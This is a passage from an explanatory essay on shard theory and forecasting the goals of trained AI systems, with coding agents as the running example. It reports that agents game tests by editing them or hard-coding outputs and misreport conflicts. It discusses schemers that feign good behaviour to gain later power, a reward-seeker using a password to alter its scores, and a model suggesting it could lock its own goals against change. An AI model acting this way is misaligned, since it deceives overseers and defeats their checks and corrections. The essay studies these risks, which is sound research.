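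Ruthenis thinks AI systems might develop in the same way, first as collections of heuristics and then with a general planner that serves them. In people, the result only approximates a utility maximizer, because the planner isn't always engaged and a strong enough shard, such as love for a child, can overrule it.

### Reflection carried out by shards

Turner has written that a wide range of agents made of shards would settle into maximizing expected utility, given enough time and the ability to modify themselves. But he thinks this is a fairly mild claim, because such an agent would choose its utility function according to the values already in its shards. The lover of dogs and diamonds wouldn't adopt a function that led her to fill half the universe with tiny dog-like shapes and half with diamond-like ones, if she could foresee that result. She also wouldn't put much effort into deciding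 what to do in bizarre situations she never expects to meet.

If Turner is right, an agent should become coherent first in the situations it expects to be in. The agent with the keys would settle on one rate for the blue and red rooms it visits every day, while its choices in a green room might still depend on which shard the room triggered.

A critic raised three worries in reply. The shards might choose badly, since they needn't be clever. They might choose a utility function that suits the AI but is terrible for people. And competition could force AI systems to become optimizers before they had worked out what they wanted. Turner had set aside practical problems with self-modification, so his argument doesn't answer the first worry. The second would remain even if the shards bargained perfectly, because people's interests count in the bargain only as far as some shard favours them.

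The same critic argued that goal-directed optimization is the only kind of motivation we know of that looks even close to stable under reflection, meaning that an agent would keep its goals after examining them. An agent that maximizes the number of keys, for instance, will refuse to adopt a new goal because it predicts that the change would leave it with fewer keys. The agent with two shards has no single goal by which to judge a change, so it may decide to value keys everywhere if it reflects in a blue room, or coins everywhere if it reflects in a red one. If shards carry out the reflection, the context in which an agent reflects can affect what it concludes.

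This instability is a reason to expect change, but the change needn't lead to a single goal. Each shard could block any revision that would weaken it, as David and John blocked each other's pizza trades. Ruthenis suggests that some shards resist removal because the person either likes that part of herself or sees that without it she would stop protecting things she cares about. Mutual vetoes can be wasteful, but the earlier proofs about incomplete preferences show that an agent that looks ahead can avoid sure losses without filling in the gaps in its preferences. Nobody has shown that such an agent would be stable under reflection. The critic explicitly allowed that someone might discover a quite different stable structure.

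People also reflect for decades without becoming maximizers of anything simple. According to Ruthenis, someone who loses her religion and someone who finds one may both still be trying to live a life she finds satisfying. That goal fits both people, but it is too broad to predict much about their behaviour, such as whether they attend religious services.

Turner also objects that people confuse two claims about future AI. He expects developers to build systems that complete tasks on their own over long periods, but he doesn't think this implies the stronger claim that one goal will organize everything such a system does. A reader of Chan's summary argued that if shards do the planning, evaluating and acting, an agent could come to behave as though it had one simple utility function while its network still consisted of shards.

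### Why knowing the shards may not be enough

In *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan*, Thomas Kwa uses "values" only for patterns of behaviour that are stable under reflection. In his terms, shards produce "behavioural tendencies", and "value formation" is the process that turns these into values. He objects to relying on shard theory because this process may be hard to predict even for someone who knows all the shards.

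Any single exchange rate between keys and coins would stop the agent from losing coins, so the need for coherence doesn't determine which rate it will adopt. If the agent weights the two shards equally, it might average their rates of six coins and one, which gives 3.5 coins per key. If it instead weights them by how often they are active, and it spends 90 per cent of its time in red rooms, the rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6, or 1.5. An agent with the first rate would buy a key for two coins and an agent with the second wouldn't, although both started with identical shards.

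Kwa doubts that bargaining between shards is the main thing that happens. He thinks he came to care about animal suffering for several reasons. His culture admired this concern. He reasoned abstractly that animal suffering resembles human suffering, which he already cared about. He also went vegan for a month and decided that his moral intuitions were better when he no longer associated animals with food. A shard against animal suffering didn't simply outbid one that tolerated it, so measuring the strength of the two beforehand wouldn't have predicted the outcome.

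Kwa and Udell looked for ways one plan could fail. Under the plan, developers would give a model strong shards for corrigibility, which means letting people correct or change it, and then make the model far more capable. Kwa worries that unfamiliar situations might lack the cues that trigger these shards. He also worries that other shards might overwrite the corrigible shards' goals, or keep getting smarter while those shards did not. He thinks the plan needs predictable bargaining to happen before the model starts doing philosophy that nobody can predict.

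Suppose one group of shards searches for increasingly powerful plans and another successfully vetoes any that work against people. As the search becomes more powerful, a shrinking fraction of the plans may pass, until the system does nothing useful.

Kwa offers all this tentatively, and he grants that the human reward system produces human values fairly reliably. That reliability is the main reason to hope that shard theory offers a way to build safe AI. It is less reassuring if much of the reliability comes from reflection after the shards have formed, because an AI system may not reflect as people do.

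### What long reasoning and memory change

Chan's toy case needs training to continue, but developers usually freeze a language model's weights when they release it. A reader discussing *LLM AGI will have memory and memory changes alignment* judged that what a model learns within a conversation is too weak to make much difference. A model might notice that two of its goals conflict and resolve the conflict sensibly, then start the next conversation with the same conflict. The reader expected developers to add lasting memory, because its absence was probably all that kept AI from doing a remote worker's job.

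*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) considers what a well-behaved model with such a memory might do. On a long task, the model keeps checking which larger goal its current step serves, which helps it avoid wasted work. The highest goal it identifies is the user's request. It may stop there, or it may consider why it follows users' requests. Its training gives no explicit answer, so it has to infer one from its own habits. It might decide that it just follows instructions, or that being harmless requires forcing people to be safe. A stranger possibility is that it concludes its weights contain many goals for different contexts and that it ought to combine them into one, in which case it would have discovered its own shards and chosen to merge them.

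The author doubts that ordinary training would prevent this. A model that abandons its task halfway through gets no reward, so training discourages changes of goal. But this pressure fades as the model learns to keep its goals, because there are fewer failures left to discourage. The model may end up with just enough resistance to changing its goals for the situations it met in training. Training also teaches the model to switch between a goal and its subgoals and to think hard about what a request means, and it would need much the same skills to question the request.

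Memory could then make a conclusion permanent. The author compares a model to a liquid while it adopts whatever goal it is given, and to a solid once it has settled its priorities. An agent that wants to make paperclips and collect stamps has a reason to decide which comes first, because otherwise a later change of mind could ruin both projects. It then has a reason to stop its future self from deciding again. In one informal session, Claude Opus 4.1 raised the idea of preventing such changes unprompted. This is an anecdote, and in September 2025 the author could find no experiments that directly studied how models are affected by reasoning about their own goals.

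People reflect on their values without becoming maximizers, but this may be weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. A kind ten-year-old who thinks hard about ethics will probably still be kind at twenty, partly because inborn reactions such as empathy keep working whatever she concludes. A language model has no equivalent, so the author thinks it is freer to reason its way to new values.

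Recent measurements don't show that longer reasoning makes models' behaviour more consistent. The inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues found in longer reasoning also appeared when models answered open-ended questions about AI safety. These questions have no single right answer, and the researchers measured only how much a model's answers varied. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently nearly every time. If it had settled views about its own survival, its answers should have varied less.

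However, when Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the models' errors became slightly more consistent. The models also had no memory of their earlier attempts, so they couldn't have detected that their answers disagreed. The researchers therefore measured how much reasoning varies when a model starts afresh each time, whereas the argument about memory concerns a model that can read its earlier conclusions.

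They also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second. This is weak evidence against the idea that intelligence brings coherence, because people may know more about the contradictions of a famous person than about those of an ant.

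A single utility function fits the choices of larger language models better than those of smaller ones, which suggests that shards may give way to one coherent goal. But these results compare separate models, each at one moment, so they can't show whether any one model began with competing shards that later merged.

### Telling the endpoints apart

One shard might come to dominate, the shards might merge into a single set of values, or they might remain separate. For example, an agent might start out willing to give up six coins for a key in blue rooms and one in red rooms. An experimenter could distinguish the three outcomes by teaching the agent that a room's colour doesn't affect what keys or coins are worth, then measuring how many coins it will give up for a key in each kind of room.

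| Outcome | Blue room | Red room | Unfamiliar green room |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key shard wins | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The shards merge | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The shards stay plural | 6 | 1 | Depends on which shard the room triggers |

The merged rate could be any fixed number, and 3 is only an example. The agent should also have the same number of keys and coins each time, because even an agent with one utility function may pay less for its hundredth key than for its first.

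An agent that seems to be governed only by its key shard may just have learned to stay out of red rooms. The experimenter can check by putting the agent in one. If it starts selling keys for two coins, the coin shard was dormant. Another sign that the shards haven't merged is that the agent pays to stay out of red rooms even though nothing in them can harm it or take its keys by force, like the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle. A merged agent would have no reason to pay, because it would make the same choices inside a red room as outside it.

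It is harder to tell whether the shards have merged or only agreed on a rate. Two separate shards could agree on a rate of three for the two familiar rooms, and the agent would then look merged in both. The green room might reveal the difference, because the agreement may not cover it. The experimenter could also give the agent extra reward for collecting coins in red rooms. If its rate then changed only in red rooms, this would suggest that the shards were still separate, since a merged agent's rate should change everywhere. This test isn't conclusive, because if the network uses the same weights in both rooms, the change could spread even between separate shards.

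For a language model, the experimenter could collect choices that conflict between contexts, show them to the model and let it write itself a note about how to decide in future. One copy would keep the note and another would not, and both would then face new choices in contexts the note didn't mention. If the note made the first copy's trade-offs consistent across those contexts, and both original goals still affected its choices, reflection would have merged the two goals. If one goal stopped affecting its choices, the other would have displaced it. If the copy followed the note only in situations like those the note described, the note would have become one more context-dependent influence.

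## Predicting the goals of a trained AI system

Suppose a company trains a language model to write code. Each training task has a written description and a set of tests, which are short programs that check the code. The model gets a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. In most tasks, code that does what the description asks also passes the tests. The company then releases the model, and customers give it jobs unlike any in its training.

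### Three ways to make the forecast

A forecaster who uses shard theory starts with the training record. She lists what the model did before it got reward, such as running the tests, reading the error messages and changing the code until the errors stopped. She also notes the context, in which tests were always present and the model could usually run them. Then she tries to find out which concepts the model was using. One model might use a concept of what the user needs, and another a concept of the tests. Both could write the same code and get the same reward, but the reward would strengthen different computations. Finally, she predicts that each learned influence on the model's behaviour will be strongest in situations that resemble the ones where it led to reward.

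A forecaster who uses a utility function looks for one goal that accounts for what the model did in training, and assumes that the model will pursue that goal with all its skill in every other situation. For a model trained on coding tasks with descriptions and tests, at least two goals fit: writing code that does what the description asks, and getting tests to pass. The forecaster can find out which is right only from tasks where the two conflict. Without such tasks, he has to guess, perhaps by choosing the goal that seems simpler.

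Someone who expects a model to seek reward predicts that it will do whatever it believes its grader would score highest. This works even after release if the model still acts as though something is scoring it. If the model is sure that nothing is, this method gives no prediction, and the forecaster must use the model's habits or its other goals instead.

### Three unfamiliar jobs

The forecasts differ most when the tests are missing, when they are wrong, and when the user wants something they don't measure.

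| Job | Shards | One goal: code that fits the description | One goal: passing tests | Reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are no tests | Writes code as before, but checks it less unless writing tests earned reward | Finds another way to check the code | Does little, or writes tests that are easy to pass | Writes what it thinks a hidden grader would accept |
| The tests contradict the description | Mostly follows the tests | Follows the description and reports the conflict | Follows the tests or edits them | Follows the tests if it thinks they decide the score |
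| The user also wants readable code | Depends on whether similar requests affected its reward | Makes the code readable if the description includes the request | Ignores the request if it gets in the way | Ignores the request unless it expects the grader to read the code |

On any of these accounts, a model that finds no tests but suspects hidden ones will probably write decent code. The accounts differ more on how carefully it will check its work, but a model may check badly because it lacks the skill. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four coding agents, including ones that run on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, build their own checks from written specifications. None produced faithful checks for more than 63 per cent of the 291 tasks. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) used 165 open-source applications and an average of 74 deliberately broken versions of each. Even the tests that frontier agents wrote caught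 fewer than 60 per cent of the broken versions, although programs generated from the same specifications passed 82 per cent of the reference tests. A forecaster should therefore first ask the model for thorough tests, then see how much worse its checking gets when nobody asks.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong and colleagues, 2025) changed the tests in coding tasks so that a model could pass them only by cheating. Frontier models often cheated, and stronger models generally did so more. According to *SpecGuard* (2026), agents given such tests commonly alter them or hard-code the expected outputs instead of reporting that the task is inconsistent.

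These results count against the forecast that the models only want code that fits the description. They don't separate the other three forecasts, which all predicted cheating. An experimenter could tell the model that a person, not the tests, will grade its work. A reward-seeker should then report the conflict, while a model that only wants tests to pass should keep cheating. A model made of shards might do either, depending on whether it was rewarded for honesty when a person was judging.

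Training may have taught models to prioritise the tests over the task description. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites two OpenAI audits of SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks for coding agents. In one version, at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks that o3 didn't consistently solve had tests that rejected working code. In another, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the public tasks were broken. These tasks are used for evaluation, not training, and the 138 were unusually hard. But if training tasks have similar faults, a model that can see the tests will sometimes earn reward for following a test that contradicts the description.

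Nobody seems to have run a direct experiment in which the user asks for something the tests don't measure, such as readable code. The experiment would be informative only if following the request made the tests harder to pass, for example if the quickest way to pass them was to write code that no newcomer could read. A shard theorist might expect the request to lose influence while the model works through a long list of failing tests, and to regain it when the user repeats the request. A model with one fixed goal should give readability the same priority throughout, as long as it retains the request.

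### Which motives does training select?

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in 2025 to compare candidate motives like these. It considers "cognitive patterns", the parts of an AI system's thinking that influence what it does. A pattern is more likely to influence the system after release if it leads to actions that cause training to keep it. The forecaster lists the possible patterns and judges how well each would lead to such actions.

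In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen describes three kinds of pattern that would do well. Fitness-seekers want influence after training for its own sake, or something that leads directly to it, such as reward. Schemers want long-term power for some other purpose, and behave well in training so that they keep influence later. Kludges are collections of goals that happen to suit the training tasks, such as getting tests to pass and flattering users.

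In an invented example, the tests contradict the description in 3 per cent of tasks. Each round of training multiplies each pattern's share of influence by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent.

| Pattern | Average reward | Influence at the start | Influence after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the description | 0.97 | 90% | 30% |
| Pass the tests | 1 | 9% | 63% |
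| Seek reward | 1 | 1% | 7% |

The best motive has lost most of its influence because of a small flaw in the tests. But the test-passing pattern still has nine times as much influence as the reward-seeking one, as it did at the start, because selection can't separate two motives that produce the same behaviour in training.

Mallen argues that the difference matters after release. A reward-seeker that came across the password to the server storing its scores would have a reason to use it. A kludge would probably carry on with the tests, since nothing in training prepared it for such an unusual strategy. A schemer might leave the password alone until using it offered more than a high score.

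Shard theorists expect something close to a kludge, but they would investigate it differently. The behavioral selection model predicts motives from how well each would have done over the whole of training, whereas shard theory predicts them from which thoughts were active when the reward arrived. Under shard theory, a model that never thought about reward is unlikely to become a reward-seeker, however well reward-seeking would have scored. The selection model can represent this by giving reward-seeking almost no influence at the start. Shard theory also predicts where each motive will be strongest, which can't be worked out from the average reward in the table. The selection model, however, shows how even rare conflicts can matter, which a forecaster could miss if she looked only at the most common training contexts.

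Mallen says the selection model leaves out reflection, which might turn out to be the main cause of AI motives. He also expects models to acquire motives from one another, much as people do through culture, once they have better memory and ways to communicate. Basic shard theory has the same gap, so a forecast based on the training record could become outdated after release.

### Counting possible goals

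When several goals fit the training record, a forecaster might try to predict which kind the model has by counting the goals of each kind. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith sets out an argument like this in a report on scheming. A model that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, tied to whatever earns reward. A schemer does well in training in order to gain power later, so it can have almost any long-term goal. A coding agent would pass its tests for this reason whether it wanted to cover the Moon in telescopes or fill the sea with marbles. On this argument, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training should produce a schemer, other things being equal.

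Carlsmith explains this strict version without endorsing it. On a looser version, which he finds more convincing, a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless there is a reason to think training avoids it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They give the example of a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems and then solves new ones. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so almost every function that gets the 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong. By the same reasoning, the network should memorize its examples and fail on new ones instead of learning to add.

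Belrose and Pope object to reasoning from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Someone who lists only "schemes" and "doesn't scheme" gets a 50 per cent chance of scheming. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has a separate slot that training fills with a goal. In their view, it learns many habits triggered by context, and people attribute a goal to it when this summarizes its behaviour. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

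In an Alignment Forum discussion, Evan Hubinger objected that *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* counts functions when it should count programs, since many programs can compute the same function. A program that memorizes the 992 answers needs about 14,000 bits to store them. If a program that adds needs only 1,000 bits, and either program can be filled out with any padding, then among very long programs those that add outnumber those that memorize by about 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ to one. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

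This answers the parody, but it doesn't establish that schemers are likely. A schemer's goal can be almost anything, so more of the program can vary, but scheming also requires long-term planning and pretence, which take up space in the program. Steven Byrnes replied that anyone worried about very capable AI is already assuming it can plan and deceive. The argument still depends on training a neural network being something like picking a program at random, and Belrose and Pope see no reason to think it is.

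*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the problem to a puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius and draws the line at right angles to it, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint anywhere in the circle. The puzzle has no answer until somebody specifies the method, and the share of possible goals that are dangerous likewise depends on how one lists the goals. The paper still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how developers train real systems. That seems about right. For the coding agent, a forecaster would learn more from a few hundred tasks in which the tests conflict with the description than from any count of imaginable goals.

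### Can trainers aim for a chosen value?

Shard theorists hope to work backwards from the values they want an agent to have to the rewards that will produce them. In 2022 Turner described how this might work for an agent that values diamonds, which he chose because they are much simpler than human values. The plan would succeed even if the agent killed everyone, as long as it made a great many diamonds.

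The trainers would start with a large model that had already learned the concept of a diamond in pre-training. It would learn to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds. The trainers would then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects that weren't diamonds. At this stage it wouldn't know about its training, so it couldn't behave well just to avoid being changed.

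The tasks would then get harder, from walking to a diamond, to winning simulated chess games, to solving increasingly difficult mazes in the real world. Each task would end with a diamond. Winning at chess would strengthen an influence that favours chess, but every task would strengthen the one that favours diamonds. Turner expected that an agent clever enough to understand its training would protect the value it places on diamonds, because it would predict that losing this value would lead to fewer diamonds.

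Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who expects alignment to be very hard, thought the plan would fail at several points. He expected rewards for approaching diamonds to produce a simple robot that never learned to think. Tasks that required thinking would also reward other things, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently, and these could become goals. Any goal about diamonds would come with related ones, such as a liking for glittering things or for being near diamonds.

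His strongest objection is that the relative strength of two shards during training may be a poor guide to which one survives when the agent reflects on these goals. For example, someone may greatly enjoy mocking her political opponents and have only a faint sense that it's wrong, yet she may decide against it when she thinks it over.

Soares also pointed out that Turner had changed the problem. The problem in Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* is to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. Turner wanted an agent that makes a lot of diamonds and may care about other things too. This is a fair complaint about what researchers would learn from solving Turner's version, but it isn't a reason to think his plan would fail.

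John Wentworth argued that trainers will sometimes reward an agent trained to seek diamonds for approaching a convincing fake. If 20 of 1,000 rewards are for fakes, an influence that favours real diamonds helps to earn 980 rewards, while one that favours anything that looks like a diamond helps to earn all 1,000. A defender of the plan replied that the agent would acquire both influences, and many others based on slightly different ideas of a diamond. Wentworth answered that these might all fail together, because whatever makes one fail will probably make others fail. The coding agent has a similar problem whenever bad code passes its tests.

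### Different values from the same training

Turner's plan also requires the trainers' choices to matter much more than accidents do. Chan agreed that some schedule of rewards would in principle produce the values trainers want, but he expected it to be hard to find. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained copies of the language model BERT on the same task, varying only the random seed and the order of the examples. The copies generalized differently.

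His other evidence was the clock arithmetic described earlier, in which a transformer's frequencies varied with its random starting point. Those transformers saw all the data at every step, so the order of the examples couldn't explain the differences. This is weaker evidence about values, because two networks can do a sum in different ways and still give the same answer. Chan also expected training for high reward to remove some of the odd values that accidents produce, unless a model was hiding them.

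Researchers could test this more directly with the coding agent. They could train ten copies with different random seeds on tasks whose tests are all correct, and ten more on tasks whose tests are sometimes wrong, then give all twenty the same contradictory jobs. If each copy in one group reported the conflict in 60 to 70 per cent of cases, and each copy in the other in 20 to 30 per cent, the rewards would have shaped the agents' behaviour reliably. If reporting ranged from 10 to 90 per cent within each group, even a perfect record of the rewards would be little use for predicting how any one copy would behave. Researchers could test the effect of task order in the same way by shuffling the tasks.

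### What good behaviour in a test shows

The accounts also differ in how many situations they imply an evaluator needs to check before release. On the utility account, a few may be enough if they distinguish between the possible goals. With eight candidate goals, three yes-or-no tests could identify the model's goal, as long as each test ruled out half of the remaining candidates and the model made no mistakes. Good behaviour in one revealing situation would then be strong evidence about behaviour in others.

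If the model is made of shards, its good behaviour in one context is mainly evidence about how it will behave in similar contexts. An evaluator who samples 300 real customer jobs at random and finds no cheating can be about 95 per cent confident that the model cheats in fewer than 1 per cent of such jobs. But if a trigger for serious misbehaviour appears in one job in 10,000, the sample has only a 3 per cent chance of including it.

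Checking every combination of triggers soon becomes impossible, since ten features, each present or absent, give 1,024 contexts. If each feature simply adds a fixed push for or against cheating, as in the shopper's toy model, the evaluator has only eleven numbers to find, a starting level and one push for each feature. Eleven well-chosen contexts could then be enough, if she runs each one often enough to measure the rate of cheating accurately. If the features interact, she will need many more. There is no general rule for how many, because nobody knows how simply the influences in a real model combine.

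For a reward-seeker, the number of contexts tested matters less than whether the model thinks something is grading it. Good behaviour in a thousand obvious tests would show little about what it does when it thinks nothing is grading it. The evaluator would need pairs of situations that differ only in whether the model believes it is being graded, or in what it believes the grader wants, as in the experiments on o3. *From personas to intentions* makes the related point that safety training might improve a model's results on evaluations without changing its motives. The paper calls for evidence that can distinguish between possible motives, especially for rare situations unlike those in training.

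### Forecasts made in advance

Turner's questions about the maze-solving mouse are the closest anyone has come to testing these accounts against each other, and the readers' specific predictions had mixed success. Nobody seems to have scored a published forecast that applies the three procedures to a current language model.

A coding agent would suit such a contest. The developer could give the forecasters the training record and ask each how often the agent would cheat on 200 jobs with faulty tests, first with no information about the grader and then with a note that a person would judge the work. Their answers could be scored with the loss used earlier for the shopper's choices. *SpecGuard* includes 22 apparent conflicts that arose naturally in recent software projects, and the agent might be less likely to treat jobs like these as a trap than jobs with deliberately altered tests. The forecasters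 would have to agree beforehand on what counts as cheating, because an agent that corrects a faulty test and tells the user has arguably done what a good programmer would do.
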